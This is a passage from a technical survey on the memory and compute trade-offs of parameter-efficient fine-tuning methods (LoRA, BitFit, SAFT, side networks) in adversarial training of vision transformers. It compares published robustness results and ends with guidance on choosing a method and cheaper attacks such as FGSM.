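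*Efficient PEFT Methods with Adaptive Checkpointing for Vision Models and VLMs* (Toktassyn and Park, 2026) reports an even smaller memory saving from LoRA. For ViT-S, a vision transformer with about 22 million parameters, peak memory was 1,944 MiB with full fine-tuning, 1,857 MiB with LoRA and 1,325 MiB with BitFit. BitFit saved 619 MiB, more than twice the size of the gradients and Adam averages it removes, so the rest of the saving must come mainly from activations.

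### Side networks and linear probing under attack

Side networks avoid the 50% limit by never running backward through the backbone. In Sung and colleagues' Ladder Side-Tuning (LST), the side network is a small transformer whose layers are 1/r as wide as the backbone's. Each of its layers receives the output of the matching backbone layer through a small trainable projection. The backbone discards its intermediate results, so the activations in memory shrink to about 1/r of the usual amount. With r = 8, LST needed 5.5 GB on T5-base, 69% less than full fine-tuning, and scored about one point lower on average across eight language tasks.

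Zhang and colleagues list memory figures for ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-B on a collection of 19 image datasets: 6.1 GB for full fine-tuning, 3.9 GB for LoRA, 3.8 GB for BitFit and between 2.0 and 2.8 GB for five side-network methods. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a 12 GB GPU has enough memory to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter language model with LST.

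In *Time-, Memory- and Parameter-Efficient Visual Adaptation* (2024), Mercea, Gritsenko and colleagues used a side network to adapt a vision transformer with 4 billion parameters. They also describe a simpler way to save memory by placing LoRA or adapters only in the last few layers. In ordinary training, the software then keeps no activations below the lowest trainable layer.

All of these savings depend on skipping some or all of the backward pass through the backbone. An adversarial attack needs that pass in full, even if the update does not. Peak memory is therefore approximately

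peak = parameter side + max(attack activations, update activations)

The formula takes the larger of the two, not their sum, because the software frees the activations after each backward pass. For the same reason, peak memory does not depend on the number of attack steps K, so PGD-7 has the same peak as FGSM. Memory would grow with K only if the program kept the intermediate results of all attack steps to differentiate through the whole attack, which standard adversarial training does not need to do.

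The table applies the ViT-B count to several methods, in the same per-layer units. The update column also shows what ordinary training would need. The attack column assumes that the program marks all parameters as frozen during the attack, so it can discard the inputs to the weight matrices.

| Method | Attack | Update | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 10 | 17 | 17 |
| LoRA on five matrices | 10 | 16 | 16 |
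| Adapters, m = 64 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| LoRA on queries, keys and values | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| BitFit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Side network, r = 8 | 11 | 2 | 11 |
| Linear probing | 10 | about 0 | 10 |

By this estimate, the activation memory for a side network rises from 2 units in ordinary training to 11 in adversarial training, slightly more than for BitFit. For linear probing, it rises from almost nothing to 10. Both methods still need less activation memory than full fine-tuning, but they lose their large advantage over other PEFT methods, which is the main reason to use them when memory is short.

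The memory saved by training nothing in the lower layers disappears in the same way. Toktassyn and Park also tested TinyViT, which begins with convolutional layers that produce very large activations, 2,498 MiB in the first stage alone. LoRA peaked at 2,170 MiB and BitFit at 4,160 MiB, although BitFit trained fewer parameters. Toktassyn and Park attribute the difference to BitFit training a bias in every layer, which requires keeping activations throughout the network, whereas LoRA lets the software discard them where nothing is trainable. In adversarial training, the gradient with respect to the pixels would have to pass through those first layers with LoRA as well, so most of the difference should disappear.

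### Measured peaks in adversarial training

Wang and colleagues measured peak memory during adversarial training of ViT-B on CIFAR-10, using SGD with momentum on an RTX 4090, a 24 GB consumer GPU. In the table, the parameter side is calculated from the parameter counts, and the last column is the measured peak minus the parameter side. All figures are in GiB.

| Method | Measured peak | Parameter side (calculated) | Remainder |
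|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.551 | 0.95 | 5.60 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 6.129 | 0.37 | 5.76 |
| SAFT | 5.582 | 0.34 | 5.24 |

The remainder should be mostly activations, which can be checked using the count of 17 units. The reported times of 1.118 seconds per step and 4.856 hours for 40 epochs imply 391 steps per epoch, and therefore a batch size of 128. A batch of 128 images with 65 tokens each has 8,320 tokens. With 17 vectors of 768 numbers per token in each of 12 layers, the activations should take 4.9 GiB. The remainder for full fine-tuning is 5.6 GiB, and temporary results and extra copies could plausibly account for the difference.

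LoRA lowered the peak by only 0.42 GiB, or 6%, and each training step took 46% longer. Its parameter-related memory is 0.58 GiB smaller, so the rest of its memory must have grown slightly. According to the count, it should have shrunk slightly, from 17 units to 16.2. The LoRA layers may have kept additional intermediate results, but either way they saved almost no activation memory.

SAFT saved 0.97 GiB, more than storing fewer gradients and momentum values can explain. The gradients and momentum for all 85.2 million parameters take 0.63 GiB, and SAFT still keeps 3.6% of them, so it should save at most 0.61 GiB. It saves that much only if full fine-tuning has a complete set of gradients in memory at the peak. Activation memory is highest when the backward pass begins, before that pass has produced any gradients, so gradients add to the peak only if the program still holds some from an earlier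 pass. Otherwise, the saving should come only from momentum, about 0.31 GiB.

Smaller activations probably don't explain the rest. Computing the full gradient of a matrix requires its full input, so SAFT should store nearly the same activations as full fine-tuning.

Differences between the programs seem more likely to explain the gap. A second copy of the gradients in the full fine-tuning run would account for 0.32 GiB, almost all of it. The method of measurement could also matter, because PyTorch keeps freed memory for reuse. Reserved memory can therefore exceed memory in use, and it also depends on the order in which a program allocates and frees its data. Wang and colleagues do not break down their totals. The calculated saving of 0.31 to 0.61 GiB is a safer basis for planning another run than the measured one.

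The same measurements suggest that adversarial linear probing would have a peak of about 3.6 GiB, 45% below full fine-tuning. This assumes that an attack keeps 10 units where full fine-tuning keeps 17, so its activations take about 3.3 GiB. Ordinary linear probing would need only about half a GiB, since it can discard each layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them.

With larger images, activations take up an even larger share of peak memory. The enlarged CIFAR-10 images that Zhao and Bagchi used have 197 tokens each instead of 65. With the same batch size and number format, the activations of the full fine-tuning run would grow to about 17 GiB, and LoRA's saving of 0.58 GiB on the parameter side would be about 3% of the peak.

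### Why a large language model saves more

LoRA's reputation for saving a lot of memory comes mainly from language models. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements by Pan and colleagues on LLaMA2-7B with a batch size of 1. Full fine-tuning needed about 60 GB and LoRA about 23 GB. LoRA reduced the optimizer state by 25 GB and the gradients by 14 GB, while its extra weights and their activations added about 2 GB.

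The difference from ViT-B comes from model size and batch size. The number of weights in a transformer layer grows with the square of its width d, while activations grow with d times the number of tokens in the batch. A standard layer has about 12d² weights, which take 192d² bytes in full fine-tuning with Adam. Its activations take 17 × 4 × d = 68d bytes per token, so the two take equal memory when the batch has about 2.8d tokens.

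For ViT-B, this threshold is about 2,200 tokens, or 33 images of 65 tokens each. Wang and colleagues used 128 images, which is well above it. For a language model with a width of 4,096, such as LLaMA2-7B, the threshold is about 11,500 tokens, far more than a single short text contains. Parameter-side memory therefore dominates when the input is one short text, and LoRA removes most of that memory.

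LoRA would still save most of this memory on such a model if training included an attack, since 39 GB of the saving came from gradients and optimizer state. PEFT is therefore most useful for reducing memory in adversarial training when the model is large and the batch is small.

### Attacking in smaller batches

Processing fewer images at once reduces activation memory without adding arithmetic. Each image has its own perturbation, so a program can attack a batch of 128 as four groups of 32 and get the same attacked images, apart from rounding differences. This cuts the memory for the attack's activations to a quarter. Very small groups may leave part of the GPU idle and take longer.

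The program can divide the update in the same way. It runs the forward and backward passes for each group in turn, adds up the gradients and changes the parameters once at the end. Shi and colleagues did this in ordinary training, processing a batch of 2,048 images 1,024 at a time. The gradients have to stay in memory between groups, so they count towards the peak, which slightly favours PEFT.

Dividing the attack alone lowers peak memory only if the attack determines the peak. This is true for linear probing and side networks, whose updates need few activations. With full fine-tuning or LoRA on five matrices, the update needs more activations than the attack, so the program has to divide the update too.

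In training mode, batch normalization computes averages over all the images processed together, so dividing a batch changes the network's output and therefore the attack. Vision transformers normalize each token separately, so dividing a batch does not change their output.

### Gradient checkpointing

Gradient checkpointing reduces memory by repeating part of the computation. During the forward pass, the software stores only the input of each layer. During the backward pass, it works from the top layer down, recomputing each layer's activations from the stored input, using them to compute gradients and then discarding them. For the 12 layers of ViT-B, it stores 12 units of inputs plus 17 units for the layer being recomputed, a total of 29 instead of 204.

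Toktassyn and Park measured reductions of this size in ordinary training. On ViT-S, checkpointing every layer lowered peak memory from 1,944 to 414 MiB for full fine-tuning and from 1,857 to 244 MiB for LoRA. The readings were taken between layers, so they may miss a brief maximum while a layer is being recomputed.

Checkpointing also raised LoRA's memory saving over full fine-tuning from 4% to 41%, because parameter-related memory had become a large part of the total. PEFT therefore works well with methods that reduce activation memory, even where PEFT alone saves little.

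This requires one extra forward pass for every backward pass. For ordinary full fine-tuning, compute rises from F + Bx + Bw to 2F + Bx + Bw, or from 3 units to 4. For PEFT methods with parameters throughout the network, it rises from 2 units to 3, a larger relative increase. Toktassyn and Park reported energy use, which closely followed training time in their runs. On CIFAR-100, energy use rose by 17% for full fine-tuning and by 39% for LoRA. Both increases are smaller than the 33% and 50% the formula predicts, but LoRA's is larger, as expected.

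In adversarial training, the extra forward pass recurs in every attack step:

T = K(2F + Bx) + U + F

for methods whose update runs backward through the backbone. With PGD-7 and equal unit costs, full fine-tuning rises from 17 units to 25, an increase of 47%. PEFT with parameters throughout the network rises from 16 to 24, an increase of 50%. Linear probing has no backward pass through the backbone to recompute in its update, so it rises from 15 to 22.

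Checkpointing only the update adds much less computation: one unit to the 17 of full fine-tuning, or 6%. Peak memory then depends on the attack's 10 units per layer instead of the update's 17. If the program also attacks the batch in four groups, the attack needs about 2.5 units per layer, and the checkpointed update needs about the same. Scaled to the measurements of Wang and colleagues, activations would fall from 5.6 GiB to about 0.8 GiB, with 6% more arithmetic. These figures are calculated and assume that the attack runs with all parameters marked as frozen.

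A program can also checkpoint only some of the layers. Toktassyn and Park tested a method that starts checkpointing once memory use exceeds half of a 2 GB budget. On ViT-S it left the first six layers alone and recomputed the other six. The results were mixed:

- With BitFit, energy use rose by 9%, compared with 30% when every layer was checkpointed.
- With LoRA it rose by 30% instead of 39%, but the peak was 1,074 MiB instead of 244.
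- With full fine-tuning it rose by 24%, more than the 17% for checkpointing every layer.

The method worked poorly on TinyViT, where the first stage alone exceeds the budget. Full fine-tuning ran out of memory at a batch size of 32, and the other methods used more energy than when every layer was checkpointed. A fixed threshold suits networks whose layers all need about the same amount of memory.

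### Compressing or avoiding stored activations

*Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces* (2026) discusses LoRA-FA, a small change to LoRA that freezes the matrix A and trains only B. This removes most of the stored activations that LoRA adds. The gradient for B is g(Ax)ᵀ, so the software can keep the short vector Ax and discard x. At rank 32, it stores 32 numbers per token instead of 768 (or instead of 3,072 for the second feed-forward matrix). On the ViT-B count, this would reduce the update from 16 units to about 10, the same as the attack, without recomputation.

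LARS, proposed in the same paper, also compresses the adapters' activations and used less memory than LoRA-FA. Gradient checkpointing lowered memory use for all the PEFT methods compared, and LARS still needed the least. However, LARS and LoRA-FA reduce only the activations needed to train the added parameters, not the 10 units that an attack needs to send a gradient through the frozen backbone.

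LoRAct, a method by Shi and colleagues, also compresses activations. It approximates each large activation matrix by the product of two thin ones, much as LoRA approximates a weight update. It uses the exact values in the forward pass and the approximation only in the backward pass.

They tested it in ordinary training on a ViT-B with LoRA, in 16-bit precision with a batch size of 1,024. Activations used 28.1 of the 28.3 GB, even though the setup already checkpointed parts of each layer. At the mildest compression setting, total memory fell to 5.1 GB and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 88.94% to 88.27%. Two settings stronger, memory fell to 3.8 GB, but accuracy fell to 81.03%.

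Compressing activations could do more harm in adversarial training. If a program used compressed activations during the attack, the gradient for the pixels would be only approximate, and the attack might produce weaker training examples. The program would also have to repeat the compression in every attack step. It could avoid both problems by using exact activations for the attack, in smaller groups of images, and compressing only for the update.

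### Storing frozen weights in fewer bits

Because PEFT doesn't update the frozen weights, they can be stored at low precision. QLoRA combines LoRA with frozen weights stored in 4 bits each, one eighth of the usual 32. Full fine-tuning cannot easily do the same, because most updates are too small to move a 4-bit weight to its next possible value.

For ViT-B, this saves at most 0.28 GiB of a peak above 6 GiB. Toktassyn and Park measured a similarly small effect on ViT-S, where QLoRA used 1,766 MiB and LoRA used 1,857 MiB. Zheng and colleagues explain that QLoRA leaves activations at nearly full precision, and activations often dominate memory use. They calculated that LST needs much less memory than QLoRA even when both use gradient checkpointing.

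The saving matters more for a backbone the size of InternViT-6B. Its frozen weights take 22 GiB in 32-bit format and about 2.7 GiB in 4-bit format, before a small overhead for scaling factors. With LoRA at 5.5%, the 4-bit format cuts parameter-side memory from 26.9 to about 7.6 GiB. LoRA's own weights, gradients and Adam averages take up most of what remains, and a lower rank would reduce them in proportion.

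The software has to convert the 4-bit weights back to a higher precision before it multiplies by them, in every forward and backward pass of the attack. This does not always make training slower overall. In Toktassyn and Park's runs on ViT-S, QLoRA took 25.4 minutes and reached 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while LoRA took 32.4 minutes and reached 88.5%. Rounding the weights also changes the model slightly, so the attacks during training target the rounded version. If the finished model will run with the original 32-bit weights, its robust accuracy has to be measured with those weights.

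## Choosing which parameters to train

Freezing most of the backbone shortens PGD training by only a few percent and often lowers peak memory only slightly. The choice between PEFT methods therefore depends mostly on how robust each one makes the model. The results below all come from training with a multi-step attack and can be compared only within a study. For full fine-tuning of an ordinary ViT-B on CIFAR-10, for example, Yuan and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 48.26%, while Wang and colleagues reported 41.16% on the same test (AutoAttack, ε = 8).

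### LoRA and FullLoRA

Yuan and colleagues started from ordinary ImageNet checkpoints and trained for 40 epochs with PGD-10. They compared, layer by layer, the parameters of an ordinary ViT-B with those of an adversarially trained one. The clearest differences were in the trainable scale and bias of the layer normalizations before each attention and feed-forward block. LoRA leaves these parameters frozen and adapts only the weight matrices.

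Their remedy, the LNLoRA module, puts a new trainable layer normalization in front of LoRA's two matrices:

h = Wx + BA · LN(x), where LN(x) = α · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + β

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in one token's vector, and α and β are the trainable scale and bias. Plain LoRA could already learn the scale, since multiplying A by α gives another matrix of the same size. The module differs from plain LoRA only in dividing by σ(x), which evens out tokens of different magnitude, and in adding the constant term BAβ.

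Dividing by σ(x) also makes the correction vary with the input, so it can't be added to W, either after training or before the attack steps, and every pass has to run through the extra layers. The normalized inputs take memory too. For ViT-B, full fine-tuning stores 17 units of activations per layer, and LoRA on five matrices stores about 16. Normalized copies would add 2 to 8 units, depending on how many modules share a normalization, so LNLoRA could need more activation memory than full fine-tuning.

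The complete method, FullLoRA, also puts modules in the classification head and in the patch embedding, the layer that turns image patches into tokens. Yuan and colleagues argue that the lowest layers need to adapt because attacked images produce different features from clean ones. They tested these choices on ViT-B and CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at ε = 8:

| Trained parameters | Number (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
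|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.15 | 82.83% | 48.26% |
| Patch embedding only | 0.04 | 41.14% | 15.13% |
| Layer normalizations only | 0.04 | 35.64% | 20.97% |
| Aurora | 0.09 | 76.09% | 39.87% |
| UniPELT | 11.42 | 84.63% | 44.63% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 4.72 | 84.11% | 45.13% |
| LoRA, also in patch embedding and head | 4.77 | 85.55% | 46.26% |
| FullLoRA, rank 32 | 4.85 | 87.16% | 46.97% |

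The modules in the patch embedding and head account for 1.1 of the 1.8 points that FullLoRA gains over LoRA, and the normalization accounts for the other 0.7. Training the existing layer normalizations alone works badly, even though they differ most between the two models.

The number of trained parameters is a poor predictor of robustness. UniPELT, which combines several PEFT methods, trains more than twice as many parameters as LoRA but is slightly less robust. Aurora, which compresses its weight updates with a tensor factorization, achieves almost 25 points higher robust accuracy than training the patch embedding, with only about 50,000 more parameters.

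FullLoRA had higher clean accuracy than full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy was lower on all five datasets tested. The gap was 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (200 classes of small images), 1.7 on CIFAR-100, 2.2 on ImageNet and 3.6 on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Plain LoRA's robust accuracy was 3.1 to 7.6 points lower than that of full fine-tuning.

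Rank had a modest effect on robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, FullLoRA reached 45.10% at rank 8, 45.82% at rank 16, 46.94% at rank 32 and 47.12% at rank 64. At rank 8, it has 1.27 million trainable parameters and does about as well as plain LoRA with 4.72 million. Going from rank 32 to 64 doubles the number of trainable parameters but adds less than 0.2 points. Memory is rarely a reason to choose a low rank for a backbone of this size, since with Adam the trainable parameters take 0.02 GiB at rank 8 and 0.14 GiB at rank 64.

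### SAFT: selecting individual weights

SAFT, the sparse method of Wang and colleagues, adds no new layers and trains a small selection of the existing weights. It makes the selection before the main training run:

1. Start from the pretrained model and run one epoch of adversarial training, called the calibration epoch.
2. For each batch, attack the current model and compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to every weight in the attention and feed-forward matrices.
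3. Give each weight a score, the average absolute value of its gradient over the epoch: s_i = E |∂L(x + δ, y)/∂θ_i|.
4. Set a mask m to 1 for the 5% of weights with the highest scores and to 0 for the rest.
5. Train for 40 epochs with the update θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ ∇L), where η is the learning rate and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mask stays fixed.

The method reportedly trains 3.1 million weights in ViT-B, or 3.6% of the backbone. It is based on the observation that adversarial gradients are very uneven across parameters. In ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the top 5% of parameters received 67.7% of the total gradient magnitude. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the share was 43.15%.

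Wang and colleagues checked whether the adversarial gradient is a useful score by training ViT-B with four different masks of the same size. They measured robust accuracy against PGD-20 at ε = 8.

| Weights selected | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.32% | 11.92% |
| Largest absolute values | 38.32% | 22.18% |
| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.33% | 25.36% |
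| Largest gradients on attacked images | 82.55% | 44.41% |

The last two masks share 31% of their weights, so selecting weights by the clean gradient misses most of those in the other mask. The type of attack matters much less. Masks computed with PGD-20, PGD-100, AutoAttack and CW-20, which uses a different loss, overlap by 83% to 92%.

Masking can reduce optimizer memory, because the optimizer needs momentum only for the selected weights. It doesn't reduce arithmetic, because the backward pass still computes every weight gradient. An implementation that only multiplies the gradient by the mask doesn't save memory either, because it keeps a full-size momentum array. Any implementation must also exempt the frozen weights from weight decay, which would otherwise shrink them at every update.

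### How robust SAFT is

Against AutoAttack at ε = 8, Wang and colleagues measured the following robust accuracies:

| Backbone and dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 32 | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 41.16% | 38.63% | 41.61% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 40.53% | 34.97% | 38.47% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 35.92% | 29.85% | 33.20% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 22.58% | 19.76% | 21.80% |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 14.92% | 4.89% | 14.34% |

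SAFT beat LoRA in every row. It beat full fine-tuning only in the first row, by less than half a point, and its clean accuracy there was 2.5 points lower. The training loss also affects the comparison. With MART, a loss that puts more weight on misclassified images, full fine-tuning of ViT-B on CIFAR-10 reached 44.73%, SAFT 40.50% and LoRA 38.00%.

Wang and colleagues attribute LoRA's collapse on TinyImageNet to the low-rank constraint, but the learning rate may also have been too low for LoRA. They give a single initial rate of 0.04, while Yuan and colleagues, who also used SGD, chose 0.1 for full fine-tuning and 5 for LoRA. With those settings, LoRA of the same rank that Wang and colleagues used reached 18.42% on TinyImageNet, against 22.07% for full fine-tuning. This suggests that low rank alone does not cause a collapse, although the learning rates are not strictly comparable because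 the two studies may scale the product BA differently.

The same doubt applies to Wang and colleagues' LNLoRA runs, which scored only 0.4 points higher than LoRA on ViT-B and no higher on Swin-B. DoRA, a LoRA variant that trains the length and direction of the weights separately, reached 40.29% on ViT-B and came closer to SAFT than LoRA or LNLoRA did.

SAFT gets most of its robustness from training only 1% of the weights. On ViT-B and CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 40.82% with a 1% budget, 41.20% with 3%, 41.61% with 5% and 41.68% with 7%. Clean accuracy rose slightly more over the same range, from 81.51% to 82.66%.

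The highest-scoring weights change during training. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the scores after the first epoch, 95.65% of the top weights were still in the original mask. The overlap was 55.73% by epoch 10 and 57.58% at the end. Two random selections would share about 5%, so the original mask remains partly relevant, but for most of the run nearly half of its weights are no longer among the highest-scoring. Wang and colleagues did not test whether reselecting the weights during training would help.

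### Selecting whole layers, and mixing losses

*SAFER* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues) does update its selection every ten epochs, but it selects whole layers. After an initial phase of adversarial training on the full model, it ranks layers by the size of their adversarial weight gradient and trains only about the top 5%. To reduce overfitting, it also uses sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes each update at slightly shifted weights where the loss is higher.

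On ViT-B and CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training reached 49.06% against AutoAttack at an ε of about 8. Adding SAM to the full model raised this to 51.84%, and SAFER reached 53.51%, so SAM alone could account for more than half of the gain. Layer selection also matters, since the chosen layers gave 50.12% on ViT-S and random layers gave 46.19%. Evaluating with PGD-20 would have been misleading, because SAFER's ViT-B scored 71.95% against it. SAFER does little to help with a tight memory limit, because its first phase has the same peak memory use as full fine-tuning.

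*Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2024) combines LoRA with several training losses. A small extra network generates separate LoRA matrices for each loss, and the method averages these matrices after training. The paper reports higher robust accuracy than full fine-tuning, but some of the improvement may come from mixing the losses rather than from the choice of parameters.

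### Ordinary and robust starting points

The methods above were mostly tested on ordinary checkpoints. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) compared six fine-tuning methods, starting from both ordinary and adversarially pretrained ImageNet checkpoints. They trained with PGD-7 and chose each method's learning rate by grid search. The table gives robust accuracy for ViT-B against PGD-10 at ε = 8.

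| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust | Caltech256, ordinary | Caltech256, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.45% | 51.62% | 25.91% | 36.68% |
| Adapters | 29.13% | 52.63% | 10.94% | 46.51% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 47.68% | 56.28% | 1.07% | 45.16% |
| BitFit | 31.19% | 52.94% | 16.07% | 47.19% |
| Visual prompts | 31.40% | 54.25% | 9.89% | 46.79% |
| Linear probing | 0.21% | 35.81% | 0.50% | 48.22% |

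Full fine-tuning was the most robust method on both datasets when training started from the ordinary checkpoint. When training started from the robust checkpoint, it was the least robust method on Caltech256 and beat only linear probing on CIFAR-10. LoRA's robust accuracy on Caltech256 was 1.07% because it failed to learn the task, as its clean accuracy of 1.01% shows.

Pretraining on more data did not make up for the lack of robust pretraining. When Hua and colleagues started from CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images and captions, full fine-tuning reached 45.26% on CIFAR-10 and 5.29% on Caltech256. Both results were lower than those from the ordinary ImageNet checkpoint.

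Zhao and Bagchi tested robust checkpoints on more datasets. These are their results for Swin-B with PGD-7 training, again against PGD-10 at ε = 8:

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | BitFit | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 50.24% | 53.43% | 57.42% | 57.78% |
| Stanford Dogs | 24.48% | 34.15% | 37.18% | 36.77% |
| Oxford Flowers | 48.43% | 41.63% | 49.70% | 49.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.08% | 35.19% | 52.71% | 58.88% |
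| CIFAR-100 | 36.17% | 24.75% | 35.28% | 36.90% |

BitFit and adapters did best on the three smaller datasets. This advantage held under AutoAttack on Stanford Dogs, where BitFit reached 29.8% and full fine-tuning 20.2%. Dataset size doesn't fully explain the advantage, because Flowers has the fewest training images, yet BitFit and adapters led by less than 1.5 points there, and full fine-tuning was ahead with a ViT-B. The advantage was among the largest on Stanford Dogs, whose images come from ImageNet, so the backbone's features already suit it.

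The training recipe can change how fine-tuning methods rank, even with the same checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning of the robust ViT-B reached 59.42% in Zhao and Bagchi's study, beating adapters, but only 51.62% in Hua and colleagues' study, where adapters did better. Both studies used the same published weights, 20 epochs and the same attacks, but different optimizers.

### Keeping the robustness of the backbone

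Hua and colleagues also fine-tuned the robust Swin-B without attacks. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning left only 0.16% accuracy against PGD-10 at ε = 8. Linear probing kept 47.10%, close to the 49.13% that full fine-tuning reached with PGD-7. It also takes a tiny fraction of the compute because, without attacks, it can reuse stored features. On CIFAR-10, linear probing kept only 21.91%, less than half of what adversarial full fine-tuning reached.

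Comparing the clean accuracy of linear probing and full fine-tuning after ordinary training can help predict which will be more robust after adversarial training. On Caltech256, ordinary linear probing had 3% lower clean accuracy than ordinary full fine-tuning in relative terms, and adversarial linear probing had 11% higher robust accuracy than adversarial full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, linear probing's clean accuracy was 8% lower and its robust accuracy 37% lower. Across 51 models on five datasets, Hua and colleagues found a correlation of 0.896 between these two relative differences.

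Part of the advantage of PEFT comes from the way full fine-tuning usually begins. The new classification layer starts with random weights, and training it together with the backbone can damage robust features. Hua and colleagues therefore trained the classification layer first, by adversarial linear probing, and then fine-tuned the model. Averaged over five datasets, the AutoAttack accuracy of full fine-tuning on Swin-B rose from 48.3% to 57.0%, while that of BitFit rose from 52.5% to 53.5%. (They tested at ε = 8 on the two CIFAR datasets and at ε = 4 on the others.)

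Stanford Dogs accounts for most of that rise. Full fine-tuning went from 42.5% to 73.5% there, the same as linear probing alone, so the second stage apparently added nothing. Without that dataset, full fine-tuning still improves from 49.8% to 52.9% and remains ahead of BitFit.

If both stages are equally long, the extra stage nearly doubles the compute, from 17 to 32 units per pair of steps with PGD-7. Training the classification layer without attacks uses less compute. On Caltech256, this raised the accuracy of full fine-tuning against PGD-10 from 49.13% to 52.85%, compared with 55.42% when the layer was trained with attacks.

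### When only an ordinary checkpoint is available

Full fine-tuning from an ordinary checkpoint can fail too. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an ordinary Swin on Aircraft, a dataset of similar-looking aircraft models, and its clean accuracy was only 7.70% at ε = 4. They found that attacks delay learning of the new task. Validation accuracy passed 5% at around epoch 10 on Caltech256, but only after epoch 30 on Aircraft.

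Ngnawé and colleagues start with ε = 0 and raise it linearly to the target. On Aircraft, this brought clean accuracy to 73.80% and raised accuracy under attack from 4.80% to 32.00%. The early epochs also take less compute because they need no attack steps. On Stanford Dogs, however, clean accuracy rose from 61.89% to 72.70%, but accuracy under attack fell from 26.89% to 24.32%. They tested only full fine-tuning, so the schedule's effect on PEFT remains unknown.

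Full fine-tuning for fewer epochs is another option when compute is limited. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 backbones on six small datasets, using full fine-tuning for 5 or 50 epochs and linear probing for 50 epochs. With 10 attack steps, 5 epochs of full fine-tuning need about a ninth of the compute of 50 epochs of linear probing. Robust checkpoints were clearly best when resources were limited. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, backbones with ordinary supervised pretraining did best on average across several kinds of perturbation, so starting from a robust checkpoint matters less when compute is plentiful.

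### A rule of choice

The checkpoint is the first thing to settle, followed by how well its features suit the dataset.

| Checkpoint | Dataset | Parameters to train |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Ordinary linear probing comes within about 3% of ordinary full fine-tuning | Adapters or BitFit |
| Robust | Ordinary linear probing falls well short | All of them, training the classification layer first; adapters if memory is short |
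| Ordinary | Any | All of them, raising ε gradually if the model is slow to learn; SAFT or FullLoRA if the optimizer state does not fit |

The 3% threshold comes from a single dataset, so it is only a rough guide. If two methods seem equally suitable, a short trial of each with its own learning rate is safer than relying on a published ranking.

The choice of parameters can depend on what fills the GPU's memory. If activations fill it, processing images in smaller groups or using activation checkpointing during the update saves memory and keeps the robustness of full fine-tuning, so there is little reason to switch to LoRA or SAFT. If the parameters, their gradients and the optimizer state fill it, LoRA saves the most memory. When training starts from an ordinary checkpoint, LoRA should then cover the feed-forward matrices as well as attention, at a rank of about 32.

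## Choosing a cheaper attack

With PGD-7, the attack takes 14 of the 15 to 17 units of compute in a training step, so an attack that uses less compute saves far more time than freezing the backbone. To reduce compute, an attack can take fewer steps, share a backward pass with the update, reuse old perturbations or run through a smaller network. All of these can weaken the training examples, and single-step attacks also risk catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness.

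### One step, with and without a random start

FGSM takes one attack step, so a training step takes F + Bx + U of compute, or 5 units for full fine-tuning, 4 for PEFT with parameters throughout the network and 3 for linear probing. *Blacksmith* (Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2023) reports times for full fine-tuning of a ViT-B that can be used to test the formula. Training took 63,649 seconds with PGD-10 and 19,921 with PGD-2. PGD-10 has eight more attack steps, so each attack step took 5,466 seconds over the whole run and the updates took 8,989. FGSM should then have taken 14,455 seconds, and it took 14,315.

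Plain FGSM starts from the clean image and often fails. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, start from a random point instead:

1. Draw a random perturbation δ₀, with each pixel value between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at x + δ₀.
3. Set δ = δ₀ + α · sign(gradient) and clip it to the range from −ε to ε.

FGSM with a random start (FGSM-RS) needs no extra passes. Wong and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, using a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. Training with plain FGSM gave a robust accuracy of 0.00%, and adding a random start raised it to 44.01%. Increasing the step size α from 8 to 10 raised it to 46.06%, but at α = 16 it fell to 0.00%. Training with PGD-7 reached 50.69%.

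Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller. The root mean square change per pixel is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

The root-mean-square perturbation per pixel for FGSM with a random start (FGSM-RS) is 7.1 at ε = 8 and α = 10. At α = 16 it rises to 8, the same as for plain FGSM, which is consistent with the collapse that Wong and colleagues saw. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the two methods with early stopping. Plain FGSM with a step size of 7 and no random start reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% of FGSM-RS.

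N-FGSM, a later variant, draws noise from a wider range, typically up to 2ε, and does not clip the resulting perturbation. It uses the same amount of compute as FGSM.

### Catastrophic overfitting in a training curve

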